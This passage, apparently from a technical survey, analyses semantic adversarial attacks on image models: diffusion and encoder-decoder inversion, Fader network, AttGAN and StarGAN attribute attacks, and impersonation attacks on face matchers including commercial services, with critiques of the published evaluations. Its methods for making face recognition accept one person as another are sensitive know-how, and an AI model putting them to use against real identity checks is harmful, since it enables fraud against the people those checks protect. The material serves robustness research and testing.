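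*Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) substitutes the source prompt's embedding C for ∅ instead of running the optimisation. The bracket in the guidance formula then becomes zero, so the guided estimate equals the unguided one for any value of s. This removes the mismatch from guidance but leaves DDIM's own error at each step. The version published in 2025, *Negative Prompt Inversion* (Miyake, 2025), reports reconstructions visually equivalent to those of existing methods at more than 30 times the speed. Visual equivalence is too weak a standard for an attack test, since differences that people don't notice may affect the attacked model.

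DDPM, the older way of running a diffusion model, adds fresh noise z_t after each denoising step:

x_{t−1} = μ_t(x_t) + σ_t z_t

Here μ_t(x_t) is the network's denoised result and σ_t sets the amount of new noise. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues choose the extra noises z_t to make the reconstruction exact. They create a noisy version of the source image at every noise level, each with its own independent noise, then solve the equation for the z_t that leads from each version to the next. Each z_t therefore corrects any error the network makes at that step. Rounding errors can still accumulate, so the procedure recomputes each image from its z_t before continuing. In one example with very strong guidance, skipping this recomputation left a PSNR below 17 decibels, or typical pixel errors of about 14% of the range.

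The equation has a solution for any sequence of images that starts with the source, however badly the network performs, so an exact DDPM reconstruction does not show how well the edit will work. The earlier method CycleDiffusion also reconstructs perfectly, but when Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues used it to turn a black car red, it did not preserve the picture's structure. Their own noise maps hold more of that structure. When they added their inversion to an existing editor that had relied on DDIM, the perceptual distance from the source fell from 0.35 to 0.27, while the edits matched the requested class as often as before. The trade-off seen in StyleGAN remains, and two settings control it. Stronger guidance makes the edit follow the new prompt more closely, and starting from a less noisy image keeps more of the source.

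In Stable Diffusion, even an exact inversion recovers only the latent code exactly. The encoder compresses a 512 × 512 photograph from 786,432 values to 16,384, and the decoder can't restore everything that was lost. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose attack in *SCA* uses DDPM inversion, criticize earlier diffusion attacks for making large changes to the content of the image. To find out how much of such a change comes from the attack, a tester has to compare the reconstruction with both the original photograph and the edited image.

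### Testing the attacked model on unedited reconstructions

The tester should run the attacked model on every reconstruction before applying an edit. The reconstruction-only error rate is the share of source images that the model gets right as original photographs but wrong after the editor reconstructs them without any edit.

A reconstruction check must use the same settings as the attack, except for the prompt, which should remain the source prompt. DDPM inversion reproduces the source only if the prompt, the guidance strength and the starting step are the same in both directions. A check under those conditions will find almost no errors, but it is less informative because the attack may use much stronger guidance.

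Qiu and colleagues tested both edited images and unedited reconstructions on four face matchers. Their attack tried to make a photograph of one person match a chosen second person. At the loosest threshold, it succeeded on about 99% of attempts or more, averaged over attributes. Unedited reconstructions matched the chosen person at most 0.23% of the time, so reconstruction error clearly didn't cause the matches. But this test couldn't show whether reconstruction made the first person unrecognisable. The threshold accepts about one in a thousand pairs of different people, so an editor that turned every face into a random stranger would also have scored about 0.1%. To evaluate an attack meant to stop a matcher recognising someone, the tester has to count how often the matcher rejects unedited reconstructions of that person.

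The following numbers are invented. A tester starts with 100 photographs that the attacked model gets right. It gets 12 of the unedited reconstructions wrong, and 60 of the images after editing. It would be natural to subtract and say that the edits caused 48 errors, but that holds only if all 12 early errors are among the 60. An edit can also happen to restore the right answer. The tester has to follow each image through both stages:

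| Invented example | Wrong after the edit | Right after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction wrong | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Reconstruction right | 51 | 37 | 88 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

In this case, the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one for 51 of the 88 images (58%) that the model still classified correctly after reconstruction. With the same totals but a different overlap, that number could range from 48 (55%) to 60 (68%). For an attacker who only wants wrong answers, the attack success rate is still 60%, because all 60 misclassified images count. The 51 images are the relevant ones for judging whether the model copes with smiles or dyed hair.

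People should check the 12 images before the tester excludes them, because some may no longer show the same person, in which case the matcher was right to reject them. The 12 are also unlikely to be a random sample. If most show heavy make-up or hats, which editors reproduce badly, the tester can learn little from the remaining 88 about people who wear them, so the test report should include the number of excluded images and a description of them.

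Reconstruction may be partly responsible even for the 51, because it can lower the model's score for the correct answer without changing the answer, so that a small edit is then enough to change it. Recording the score for the photograph, the reconstruction and the edited image shows how much of the fall came from each stage. For example, if the score for "same person" drops from 0.90 to 0.55 on reconstruction and to 0.45 after a smile is added, with a threshold of 0.50, the smile accounts for less than a quarter of the fall.

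## Searching the attribute controls of Fader networks and AttGAN

Once an encoder-decoder can reconstruct the source image, an attacker edits the image by changing the attribute values fed to the decoder. How faithful the edit stays to the source depends on how the editor learned to separate an attribute from the rest of the face. Fader networks and AttGAN, both from 2017, learned this separation in different ways. In 2019, Joshi and colleagues used both to attack the same gender classifier.

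### Removing the attribute from the latent code

Photo collections rarely contain the same picture of a person with and without glasses, so a network can't learn to add or remove glasses from paired examples. In *Fader Networks*, Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues (2017) instead used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with labels for 40 attributes. They trained an encoder E and a decoder D to reconstruct each portrait x from its latent code E(x) and its true attribute labels y. This training alone lets the decoder ignore y, because E(x) already contains the attribute information.

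They therefore trained the encoder to defeat a discriminator, the network that predicts y from the code. For one image, the loss for the encoder and decoder is

L = ‖D(E(x), y) − x‖² − λ · log P(1 − y | E(x)).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second term falls as P(1 − y | E(x)), the probability that the discriminator assigns to the wrong attribute values, rises. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the encoder-decoder. If the code no longer shows whether there are glasses, the decoder can draw them correctly only by using y, so y controls whether they appear.

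If the weight λ is too large, the encoder discards information that the decoder needs and the images blur, but if λ is too small, the attribute stays in the code and the control has little effect. Lample and colleagues raised λ from 0 to only 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps, and found this slow increase critical.

The training labels are 0 or 1, but after training the decoder also accepts values in between, like a fader on a mixing desk. That makes the control suitable for a gradient search, which needs to take small steps.

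Lample and colleagues asked paid online workers to judge small versions of the edited images. The workers' answers matched the requested value 76.6% of the time when the editor reversed the glasses attribute, 66.2% for an open or closed mouth, and 97.1% for a smile. So an attacker who moves the "eyeglasses" control can't assume that viewers will see glasses. The workers took 45.3% of the images with reversed glasses for real photographs, compared with 78.8% of unedited reconstructions. The researchers didn't test whether the person stayed recognisable after an edit. They pointed to the very low reconstruction error, but that error is measured at the original attribute values, so it can't show whether an edit changes the person's apparent identity.

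### Checking the edited image instead

He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) argued in *AttGAN* that Fader networks constrain the code too much. Age or gender affects most of a face, so an encoder that removes every trace of it also removes detail that the decoder needs to rebuild the person. AttGAN drops this constraint and uses a classifier on the output to check that the edit worked.

During training, AttGAN decodes each code z = E(x) twice, once with the photograph's own attributes a and once with new attributes b. The loss is

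L = 100 · ‖x − D(z, a)‖₁ + 10 · L_class(D(z, b), b) + L_adv(D(z, b)).

The first term penalises differences between the source and its unedited reconstruction. The second is small when an attribute classifier trained on real photographs detects the attributes b in the edited image, and the third is small when a discriminator scores that image as realistic.

None of these terms compares the edited image with the source, because no correct edited photograph is available. He and colleagues suggest that the network's ability to preserve details carries over from reconstruction to editing because it learns both tasks at once. When they removed the reconstruction term, the requested attributes still appeared but the faces changed identity.

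Without the realism term, the network returned little more than the source image with some noise, even though it still had to satisfy the attribute classifier. He et al. suggest that the editor had in effect learned an adversarial attack, and that the noise caused the classifier to label the image as having the attributes. An attribute classifier's output is therefore weak evidence that an edit is visible.

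A single AttGAN model handled 13 attributes, but a Fader network gave blurry results when He et al. trained it for several attributes at once. Gender is one of the 13, and an attack on a gender classifier has to keep it fixed because changing it changes the correct answer.

### From the classifier's score to the control

Joshi and colleagues adapted a loss from an earlier pixel attack by Carlini and Wagner. Let f_y be the classifier's score for the source image's label and f_t the highest score for any other label. The attacker lowers

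L(a) = max(0, f_y(G(x, a)) − f_t(G(x, a))),

which is positive while the correct label wins and reaches zero when another label draws level. The published formula subtracts the scores in the opposite order. With that version the loss is zero for as long as the classifier is right, so the search would stop before its first useful step. Since the reported attacks worked, this is presumably a misprint, but anyone who copies the formula has to reverse it.

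Backpropagation then gives the effect of each control a_j on the loss:

∂L/∂a_j = Σ_p (∂L/∂x̃_p) · (∂x̃_p/∂a_j)

The sum runs over the values p that make up the edited image x̃, of which a 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608. The first factor comes from the classifier and measures how the loss responds to each value. The second comes from the editor and measures how that value responds to the control. A pixel attack can use the first factor alone to change each value, whereas an attribute attack makes progress only when the changes that the control produces also raise the classifier's loss.

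Joshi and colleagues updated the controls with Adam, a standard gradient optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. To keep the images valid, they limited the controls to values from −3 to 3 for Fader networks and from −1 to 1 for AttGAN.

The wider range goes far beyond the training labels. A Fader network receives each attribute as a pair (1 − a, a), so a setting of 3 enters the decoder as (−2, 3), whereas every training image had (1, 0) or (0, 1). Some of the edited faces in the paper show severe artefacts, though the classifier still labelled those examples correctly. A tester who wants to know about ordinary glasses should keep the control between 0 and 1, or at least look at the faces the editor produces at both ends of the range.

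The attack has three versions for Fader networks:

- **Single attribute:** one network with one control.
- **Multi-attribute:** one network with several controls. Such networks were hard to train because facial attributes tend to occur together, and they tended to collapse into producing only a few kinds of output.
- **Cascade:** several single-attribute networks in a row, each editing the output of the one before, with one search over all the controls. This avoids training a multi-attribute network, but reconstruction errors accumulate from one network to the next and the faces come out less sharp.

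### Why a second control can flip the answer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier's score for "female" minus its score for "male" is

s = 2.0 − 1.5a − 0.8b,

where a adds glasses, b lightens the skin, and both run from 0 to 1. The classifier answers "female" while s is positive. Glasses alone can lower s to 0.5 and lighter skin alone can lower it to 1.2, so neither control flips the answer. Together they bring it to −0.3, and the answer becomes "male".

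Only 3.75% of the possible settings work, and they all lie in one corner. There, a must exceed 0.8 when b is at its maximum, and b must exceed 0.625 when a is at its maximum. Ten random tries would have about a 32% chance of hitting this corner at least once. A gradient search would always find it, because s falls steadily towards the corner from any starting point.

Adding an attribute control to an editor cannot weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can leave the new control unchanged. However, the search may find a weaker attack if it works poorly in the larger space.

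### The attack on a gender classifier

The attacked model was a small network with three convolutional layers, trained on CelebA and 99.7% accurate on unedited faces. Joshi and colleagues ran every version of the attack on the same 500 photographs as the glasses search, and compared each version with whichever of ten random settings gave the highest classification loss.

| Editor | Controls | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after worst of ten random settings |
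|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, single | Glasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, single | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader, single | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, multi | Glasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, multi | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader, multi | Glasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
| Fader, cascade | Glasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Fader, cascade | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
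| AttGAN | Glasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

All of these figures count changed answers, whether or not people would still have given the edited faces their original label.

For Fader networks, accuracy fell from 14–52% with one control to 1–3% with three controls in the same network. Joshi and colleagues report in their supplement that the accuracy of a classifier that sorted faces by age also fell, from 48–70% with single controls to 7–28% with three in one network.

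The single-attribute and multi-attribute networks differed in more than their number of controls. Joshi and colleagues used ready-made single-attribute networks from Lample and colleagues but trained the multi-attribute ones themselves. No single-attribute network controlled chubbiness or pale skin, so either attribute might account for much of the fall. A clean comparison would use one multi-attribute editor and lock its controls in turn.

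The cascades don't fit the pattern. Editing nose shape alone reduced accuracy to 14%, but the two cascades that included it reduced accuracy only to 18% and 20%. A perfect search could have set the other controls to reproduce the face and changed only the nose, so either the search missed good settings or the extra reconstructions weakened the attack.

The paper's text also contradicts itself on this point. It first reports that attacks with several attributes outperform those with one, which agrees with the table. It later calls single-attribute attacks "more powerful", but explains this by saying that more degrees of freedom should make an attack more effective. That explanation supports the opposite claim, so the two kinds of attack were probably swapped by mistake.

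### When ten random settings beat the optimiser

The classifier still labelled 70.4% of the photographs correctly after the gradient search over five AttGAN controls, but only 32.8% after ten random settings of the same controls. So for at least 188 of the 500 photographs, the random settings produced an error that the gradient search missed. The gradient search alone would have made the classifier look fairly robust to these edits.

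A gradient search can fail when a control's effect on the score changes direction. Suppose the score s depends on one control c between 0 and 1, as s = 1 + 2c − 4c². At c = 0, increasing c raises the score, so a search that starts there and tries to lower the score stays at 0, where s is 1. But s is negative for every c above about 0.81, and at least one of ten random values of c falls in that region 88% of the time. The AttGAN figures are what one would expect if this happened, but they don't prove that it did.

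Earlier work on rotating and shifting images found the same weakness. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports that a few random queries are usually enough for those attacks, while gradient methods are ineffective. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found the most errors with a grid search over 775 combinations of shift and rotation, and a finer grid of 7,500 lowered accuracy only slightly further. Grids soon become too large to search as controls are added. Five values for each of five controls make 3,125 images per photograph, and ten controls make nearly ten million. Joshi and colleagues chose gradients partly for this reason. Running the gradient search from several random starting points, and counting any error that either method finds, is a compromise that takes little computation.

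Joshi and colleagues attribute the better result with six AttGAN controls to the larger number of attributes. Adding eyebrows did reduce accuracy after the gradient search by 31 points, to 39.4%. But random settings of the other five controls had already reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and an attacker with six controls could use those same settings by leaving the eyebrows alone. Much of the improvement therefore came from the gradient search failing less often than it had with five controls. With six, it did only slightly better than random sampling, which reduced accuracy to 40.4%, a difference of five photographs.

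The AttGAN results also don't separate errors caused by reconstruction from errors caused by the edits. Joshi and colleagues infer from the random settings that reconstruction error hardly affects the classifier. This is reasonable for the single-attribute Fader networks, because the classifier was still correct on 89% to 96% of the photographs after all ten random edits. The inference is much weaker for AttGAN, where most photographs were misclassified after at least one edit. Each random edit might still have had a fairly small effect, since if ten independent edits each left 89% of answers correct, the classifier would be right on all ten for about 31% of photographs. AttGAN's error rate on reconstructed but unedited photographs would show how many errors reconstruction alone causes.

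### The comparison with pixel attacks

Joshi and colleagues also compared their attack with attacks that change pixels directly. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 1.74, the largest change their multi-attribute attack had made. Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method left the classifier 91.6% accurate. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller steps and brings the image back within the bound after each one, left it 26.2% accurate. Accuracy was 0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 1% under the best multi-attribute attack. The paper concludes that semantic attacks can outperform the one-step method and PGD.

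Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the bound lets an attacker change any pixel to any value between −0.74 and 0.74. The attacker could even replace a photograph of a woman with a photograph of a man at 74% of its normal contrast. Every competent pixel attack should therefore bring accuracy close to zero, as the Carlini-Wagner attack did.

Joshi and colleagues' choice of bound leads to the same conclusion. Every image from their best multi-attribute attack lies within 1.74 of its source, so a pixel attacker could have produced exactly those images and reduced accuracy to 1%. PGD reduced it only to 26.2%, so it missed an available error on at least a quarter of the photographs. This suggests that the baseline was badly tuned, perhaps with too few steps or steps of the wrong size, and the result is weak evidence about whether attribute edits are stronger than pixel changes. The one-step method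 is an even poorer comparison at this bound, because the gradient at the source image is reliable only for small changes.

A fairer test would limit the pixel attack to changes small enough to keep the label, limit the attribute attack to a range of edits that people had checked, and then compare the valid success rates.

### A bound for linear classifiers

Joshi and colleagues also studied the number of controls, k, in a simpler setting where they could vary it freely. They made noisy 10 × 10 images of handwritten digits, trained a small network to separate 0–4 from 5–9, and let the attacker change each image in k chosen directions. The network's accuracy fell as k rose. Attacks that added something to the image did more damage than attacks that rescaled parts of it, and passing the result through a simple nonlinear function weakened both kinds of attack. They called the weakening somewhat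 surprising and did not explain it.

Their theorem covers only the additive attack on a linear classifier. The images x come from two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, centred on θ* and −θ*, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The classifier returns the sign of ⟨ŵ, x⟩, where ŵ is a vector of length 1. The attacker may add any combination of the k columns of a matrix U, which are at right angles to one another and have length 1, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. Write

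m = ⟨ŵ, θ*⟩ and r = ‖U‖∞,₁ · ‖ŵᵀU‖∞ · ε.

Here m is the average score in favour of the correct class. The factor ‖ŵᵀU‖∞ is the classifier's greatest sensitivity to any one direction, and ‖U‖∞,₁ converts the limit on pixels into a limit on the controls. If m ≥ k·r, the share β of images for which a successful attack exists satisfies

β ≤ exp(−(m − k·r)² / 2σ²).

The proof first shows that the attacker can lower the score by at most k·r. An attack can then succeed only if the image's original score was no higher than that, and the formula bounds the probability of such a low score under Gaussian noise. (The supplement prints √k in place of k when it states the theorem, but its proof arrives at k.)

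With invented values of m = 3, σ = 1 and r = 1, the theorem guarantees that at most 13.5% of images are vulnerable to one control and at most 61% to two. With three controls the bound is 100%, so it is no longer informative. The actual risk is lower. About 2.3% of images are vulnerable if one control can lower the score by 1, and about 16% are if two controls can lower it by 2.

The theorem thus limits the damage an attacker can do but doesn't prove that any attack succeeds. Although the bound rises with the number of controls k, an extra control may have no effect. Joshi and colleagues stress that their bound depends on the number of controls, whereas an earlier bound for pixel attacks depended on the number of pixels d. But their bound can still depend on d through ‖U‖∞,₁, which equals √d for a single control that brightens every pixel equally.

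The theorem doesn't cover Fader networks or AttGAN, because their controls change different pixels on different faces and the effect of one control can depend on the setting of another. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis doesn't apply directly to deep classifiers either, so the case for more controls on real faces rests on the experiments.

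## Interpolating StarGAN's internal features

Joshi and colleagues searched over one to six attribute values per photograph. An attacker can instead search over the hundreds of thousands of internal numbers that an editor computes between its input and output, as Qiu and colleagues did with StarGAN in 2020. Against one face matcher, searching over a single attribute value succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, while searching over the internal numbers succeeded in 100%. But this search has so much freedom that it is doubtful whether the result is still an attribute edit.

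### One generator for many attributes

Earlier image-translation networks converted between two groups of photographs, such as people with black hair and people with blond hair. Converting in every direction among four groups took twelve generators. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *StarGAN*, replaced them with one generator G, which receives a photograph x and a list c of the attribute values wanted. Each value in c fills an extra channel alongside the three colour channels of the photograph. The generator's loss is

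L = L_adv(G(x, c)) + L_class(G(x, c), c) + 10 · ‖x − G(G(x, c), c′)‖₁,

where c′ holds the photograph's original values. The first two terms reward realism and the requested attributes, as in AttGAN. For the third, the generator edits the photograph and then edits the result back.

StarGAN's third term constrains the edited image more than AttGAN's loss does, because AttGAN's loss compares the source only with an unedited reconstruction. If turning the hair blond erases a scar, StarGAN's generator will struggle to restore the scar when it converts the edited image back to the original. But a generator can still satisfy this term if it widens the nose in the edit and narrows it again when reversing the edit.

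Choi and colleagues asked 146 paid workers to choose the best result from four editors, based on realism, edit quality and how well each preserved identity. StarGAN won 66.2% of the votes for hair colour and 70.6% for age, but only 39.1% for gender. One of its rivals compressed each face into a short vector and preserved identity less well. Choi and colleagues conjecture that StarGAN preserves identity better because its latent code is a feature map, a grid with a list of numbers at each position, which preserves information about where things are in the picture.

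Researchers have since moved on to newer editors. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), StarGAN can edit only local areas and learns one fixed mapping for each label. Its successor, StarGAN v2, replaced the labels with codes that allow several styles.

### Mixing two feature maps

The attack starts by making an edited partner for the source image. Suppose the source shows a dark-haired woman, and the attacker wants a face matcher to accept her as a particular other person. The attacker changes the "blond hair" value in c from 0 to 1, which gives a new list, c_new. The first part of the generator, the encoder E, then processes the source twice, once with each list. The attacker mixes the two feature maps number by number, and the rest of the generator, the decoder D, turns the mixture into an image:

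f* = β ⊙ E(x, c) + (1 − β) ⊙ E(x, c_new)

x* = D(f*)

Here ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and β is a tensor, an array of weights between 0 and 1, with one for each number in the feature map. Weights of all 1s reconstruct the source, and all 0s give the plain edit with blond hair.

Qiu and colleagues compared this with varying the attribute value itself, which takes only one number, α:

c* = αc + (1 − α)c_new, with x* = G(x, c*)

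To find the weights, the attacker runs gradient descent through the matcher and the decoder to minimise

L(β) = max{κ, Φ(x*, x_tgt)} + λ · S(β).

Here Φ is the distance between the matcher's vectors for the edited image and for a photograph x_tgt of the target person. The threshold κ is the distance below which the attacker counts the two as a match. Once the distance falls to κ, moving closer no longer lowers the loss. The last term is the smoothness penalty:

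S(β) = Σ ‖β_{h+1,w} − β_{h,w}‖² + Σ ‖β_{h,w+1} − β_{h,w}‖²

β_{h,w} is the list of weights at row h and column w, so S is small when neighbouring positions have similar weights. This discourages speckled patterns. In the code that Qiu and colleagues released, the script *verification_attack.py* sets λ to 0.01. It also spends 300 gradient steps per source image on the correction for reconstruction error.

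### One free number or 401,408

Qiu and colleagues took 1,280 people from CelebA, paired each with another person to impersonate, and retrained StarGAN on 17 attributes at 112 × 112 pixels. They attacked four face matchers built on ResNet, a standard deep image network. Each matcher had 50 or 101 layers and was trained with a softmax or cosine loss. At the loosest threshold, each wrongly accepts about one in 1,000 pairs of different people (its false-match rate).

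Varying α fooled the 101-layer softmax matcher for one of 1,280 pairs (0.08%) and each of the other three matchers for two to four pairs (0.16% to 0.31%). A matcher with this false-match rate would accept about one pair without any attack, so the edits did little better than chance. The supplement reports the same four rates for plain edits, which change the attribute fully without any search, so searching over α added nothing. Mixing the feature maps succeeded for every pair.

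The size of β follows from StarGAN's architecture. The encoder halves the resolution twice, so a 112 × 112 image produces a 28 × 28 feature map. Choi and colleagues' published generator has 256 channels at that point, but the supplement to the attack lists 512 because *verification_attack.py* gives the first layer 128 filters instead of the original 64, and the number of filters doubles each time the resolution halves.

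| What the search can vary | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| One attribute value, α | 1 |
| Every pixel value of the image (112 × 112 × 3) | 37,632 |
| The feature map in StarGAN's original size (256 × 28 × 28) | 200,704 |
| The feature map used in the attack (512 × 28 × 28) | 401,408 |

The attack can therefore adjust more than ten times as many weights as the image has pixel values. The weights are more constrained than pixels, though, because each feature must stay between its values in the source and the edited partner. Where the two feature maps agree, the weight has no effect.

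Suppose a feature map had only two numbers, (0, 0) for the source image and (1, 1) for the edited image. Varying α follows a single path between these points. Using a separate weight for each number can reach any point in the square between them, including (1, 0), which may not correspond to any amount of blond hair.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps an attacker. Suppose n features differ between the two maps, and moving any one to its edited value shifts the matcher's score by e, up or down at random. If all the features move together, most of the shifts cancel and the total is around e√n. If the attacker moves only the half that help, the total is en/2. With n = 401,408, the second total is about 300 times the first. Real features are not independent, and many hardly differ between the two maps, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

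Success depends on the choice of layer as well as the number of weights. At a stricter false-match rate of one in 10,000, mixing at the chosen layer succeeded for 99.45% of pairs (the supplement gives 100%). Mixing at an earlier layer with the same number of weights succeeded for only 59.53%, and mixing at a layer near the output, with four times as many weights, succeeded for 73.52%.

The smoothness penalty compares neighbouring positions but not channels, so it restricts β less than it may seem to. If each channel has one constant weight across the image, the penalty is zero and the attacker still has 512 numbers to choose. Qiu and colleagues went from one free number to hundreds of thousands without testing anything in between. A search with one weight per channel, or with all 17 attribute values varied together, would show how much freedom the attack needs.

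The 0.08% is compatible with the results that Joshi and colleagues got with attribute values. They only had to flip a gender classifier's label, whereas an impersonation attack has to make a face match one specific other person.

### An edit, or a pattern guided by one

The loss L(β) does not reward blond hair. If dark hair brings the face closer to the target, the search can keep the weights over the hair near 1 and use other features that the blond-hair edit happened to change. The attribute determines which features can change and by how much, and the search's choice among them depends on the matcher and the target.

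The published images partly support calling the result an attribute edit, because the changes were concentrated in regions related to the attribute, while a pixel attack's changes were spread evenly across the picture. But the choice of attribute hardly mattered at the loosest threshold, where Qiu and colleagues report almost 100% success across the attributes. It seems unlikely that glasses, wavy hair and rosy cheeks would each make a person resemble the same target person. In their supplement, they also credit the success to the adversarial perturbations added through interpolation, because the plain edits failed.

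At the stricter false-match rate of one in 10,000, edits to "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows" succeeded for less than half of the pairs, while success rates for "pale skin" and "eyeglasses" fell much less. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the matchers had learned to handle changes in local shape better than changes in colour. But an edit to the skin probably also changes features all over the face, so the search can alter more of the face than it can with an edit to the eyebrows.

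Another of their experiments favours this second explanation. They attacked a landmark detector, a network that locates points such as the corners of the eyes, with eight of the attributes. Glasses and pale skin again worked best, and arched eyebrows worst. A landmark detector and a face matcher do different tasks, so the shared order may come from the editor. A tester can check this by counting how many features each attribute changes before comparing the success rates. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) criticises earlier attacks for changing a single attribute indiscriminately, and selects the most significant attributes for each face.

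The StarGAN+CW baseline helps separate the effect of the edit from that of the pattern. It makes the plain edit first, then runs the Carlini-Wagner (CW) pixel attack on the edited image. If the visible edit made the attack effective, this combination should do about as well as mixing features. All three attacks reach 100% on the matcher they were designed against, so they have to be compared by how well they transfer to other models. The table shows how often images made against the 101-layer softmax matcher fooled three other matchers and two commercial services, Face++ and AliYun, all set to accept one in 1,000 pairs of strangers.

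| Tested model | CW alone | Plain edit, then CW | Feature mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 53.0% | 61.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 57.9% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 61.7% | 69.5% | 88.8% |
| Face++ | 37.2% | 47.5% | 67.7% |
| AliYun | 18.0% | 20.0% | 36.5% |

Making the plain edit first added about 10 points on Face++ and 2 on AliYun, and mixing features added another 20 and 16.5. Most of the advantage therefore came from how the attack builds its pattern. The figures support Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that an edit followed by a pixel attack can't reproduce their adversarial examples, but don't show that the matchers fail because of the named attribute.

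The decoder may explain part of the advantage, since it was trained to produce faces and tends to turn mixed features into something face-like. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) describes the method as very similar to its own idea of building perturbations from face-like features. The evidence suggests that the attribute edit confines and shapes an adversarial pattern rather than fooling the matcher by itself.

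### Seventeen tries against one

For each pair of people, the attack produced 17 images, one for each attribute. Qiu and colleagues counted the pair as a success if any of the 17 fooled the matcher, whereas the CW attack produced only one image per pair. The supplement also gives the average over the 17 attributes and the share of pairs for which all 17 worked. The following figures are for a false-match rate of one in 10,000:

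| Attacked matcher | Any of 17 | Average | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 100% | 83.5% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-101, softmax | 100% | 76.6% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 100% | 95.6% | 67.0% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 100% | 91.1% | 48.7% |

With one image per pair, the CW attack succeeded for 100% of pairs on every matcher, so it was the more reliable of the two attacks per image when the attacker had full access.

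Counting a pair as a success if any of its 17 images works makes sense for an attacker who can test them all and keep the best, but it gives little information about a particular edit. If each image had only a 24% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one would work for 99% of pairs. The actual results were far from independent. With an average success rate of 76.6%, independent attempts would all succeed for at most about 1% of pairs, but with the 101-layer softmax matcher, all 17 succeeded for 19.8%. Some pairs were apparently easy whatever the attribute, perhaps because the matcher already placed the two people close together.

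The 2021 patch paper reran the released code for its own comparison and also counted a pair as a success if any attribute worked. This repeats the test independently, but counting successes this way gives the method the same advantage as before.

### Transfer and the commercial services

The images transferred poorly to other matchers when the attack stopped as soon as it met the threshold. When the threshold was set to a false-match rate of one in 1,000 for both making and testing the images, those made against the 101-layer softmax matcher fooled the other three 10.8% to 23.6% of the time. When it was set to one in 10,000 for both, the success rate didn't exceed 0.5% for any combination of matchers.

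Transfer improved when Qiu and colleagues made images to meet a much stricter threshold than the one used to test them. The script compares squared distances between vectors of length 1, so each threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. For the 101-layer softmax matcher, a false-match rate of one in 1,000 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.38, and one in 10,000 to about 0.70. The strictest setting used to make images required 0.85. Among images made at the one-in-10,000 threshold that fooled the first matcher, 84% to 89% also fooled a second matcher at the one-in-1,000 threshold, as the table above shows.

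The same approach worked on Face++, where the success rate rose from 20.0% to 58.3% and then to 67.69% as the setting for making images became stricter. The changes also became more visible, and people in a user study found the images less plausible. On AliYun, the strictest setting had a success rate of 36.5%. The attack sent no queries to either service while making the images. When both services were set to accept only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers as matches, the rates fell to 48.21% on Face++ and 19.5% on AliYun. On a third service, Microsoft Azure, 15.63% of the images passed.

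Unedited photographs of the wrong person passed Face++ 2.04% of the time, and plain StarGAN edits passed 4.21% of the time, so neither explains much of the feature attack's 67.69% success rate. The strongest pixel attack tested reached 56.12% on Face++ and 30% on AliYun. It could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, while the feature attack had no such limit, so the comparison didn't control for how visible the changes were.

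The AliYun percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test used 200 pairs. If so, the lead over the best pixel attack was 13 pairs at the looser threshold and only 3 at the stricter one. These results are for the services as they were in 2020, and current versions may perform differently.

Later work also casts doubt on the value of spreading a change over the whole face. *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-guided Adversarial Inpainting* (2023) reports that altering only a small patch transfers better than this attack, and suggests that the smaller area is the reason. More recently, *StyleAT* built its attack on StyleGAN3 and compared it with DiffPrivate, which it treats as the state of the art.

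Training on pixel attacks gave little protection against the feature attack. Qiu and colleagues trained a network to recognise ten people, using adversarial images with pixel values changed by up to 8 out of 255. The network was 86.7% accurate on unaltered photographs and 46.7% accurate under a pixel attack with the same limit, but 10% accurate under the feature attack, no better than guessing. The feature attack made changes larger than that limit, which the training had not prepared the network for.

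### A car beside a pedestrian

Qiu and colleagues also applied the method to photographs of city streets, using an editor controlled by a label map, which marks each pixel as road, car, person and so on. They added a car to the map next to a pedestrian and mixed the features of the original and edited scenes. The feature map had 1,024 channels at 16 × 16 positions, which gives 262,144 weights for an image with 196,608 pixel values. In one published example, the segmentation model missed the pedestrian, who was still visible beside the new car. In another, it labelled a cyclist as a pedestrian.

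Inserting a car adds an object rather than changing an attribute. It also changes the correct labels of the pixels the car covers, including any that showed the pedestrian, so a tester has to relabel the edited scene before counting errors.

The supplement reports an attack success rate of 83.8%, plus or minus 11.2 points, measured as the share of pixels that received the label the attacker wanted. It doesn't report the share of scenes in which a pedestrian disappeared. To tell whether the optimised weights were needed, a tester would also have to run the segmentation model on the same scenes with the car inserted and the features left unmixed.

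## Editing real photographs through StyleGAN

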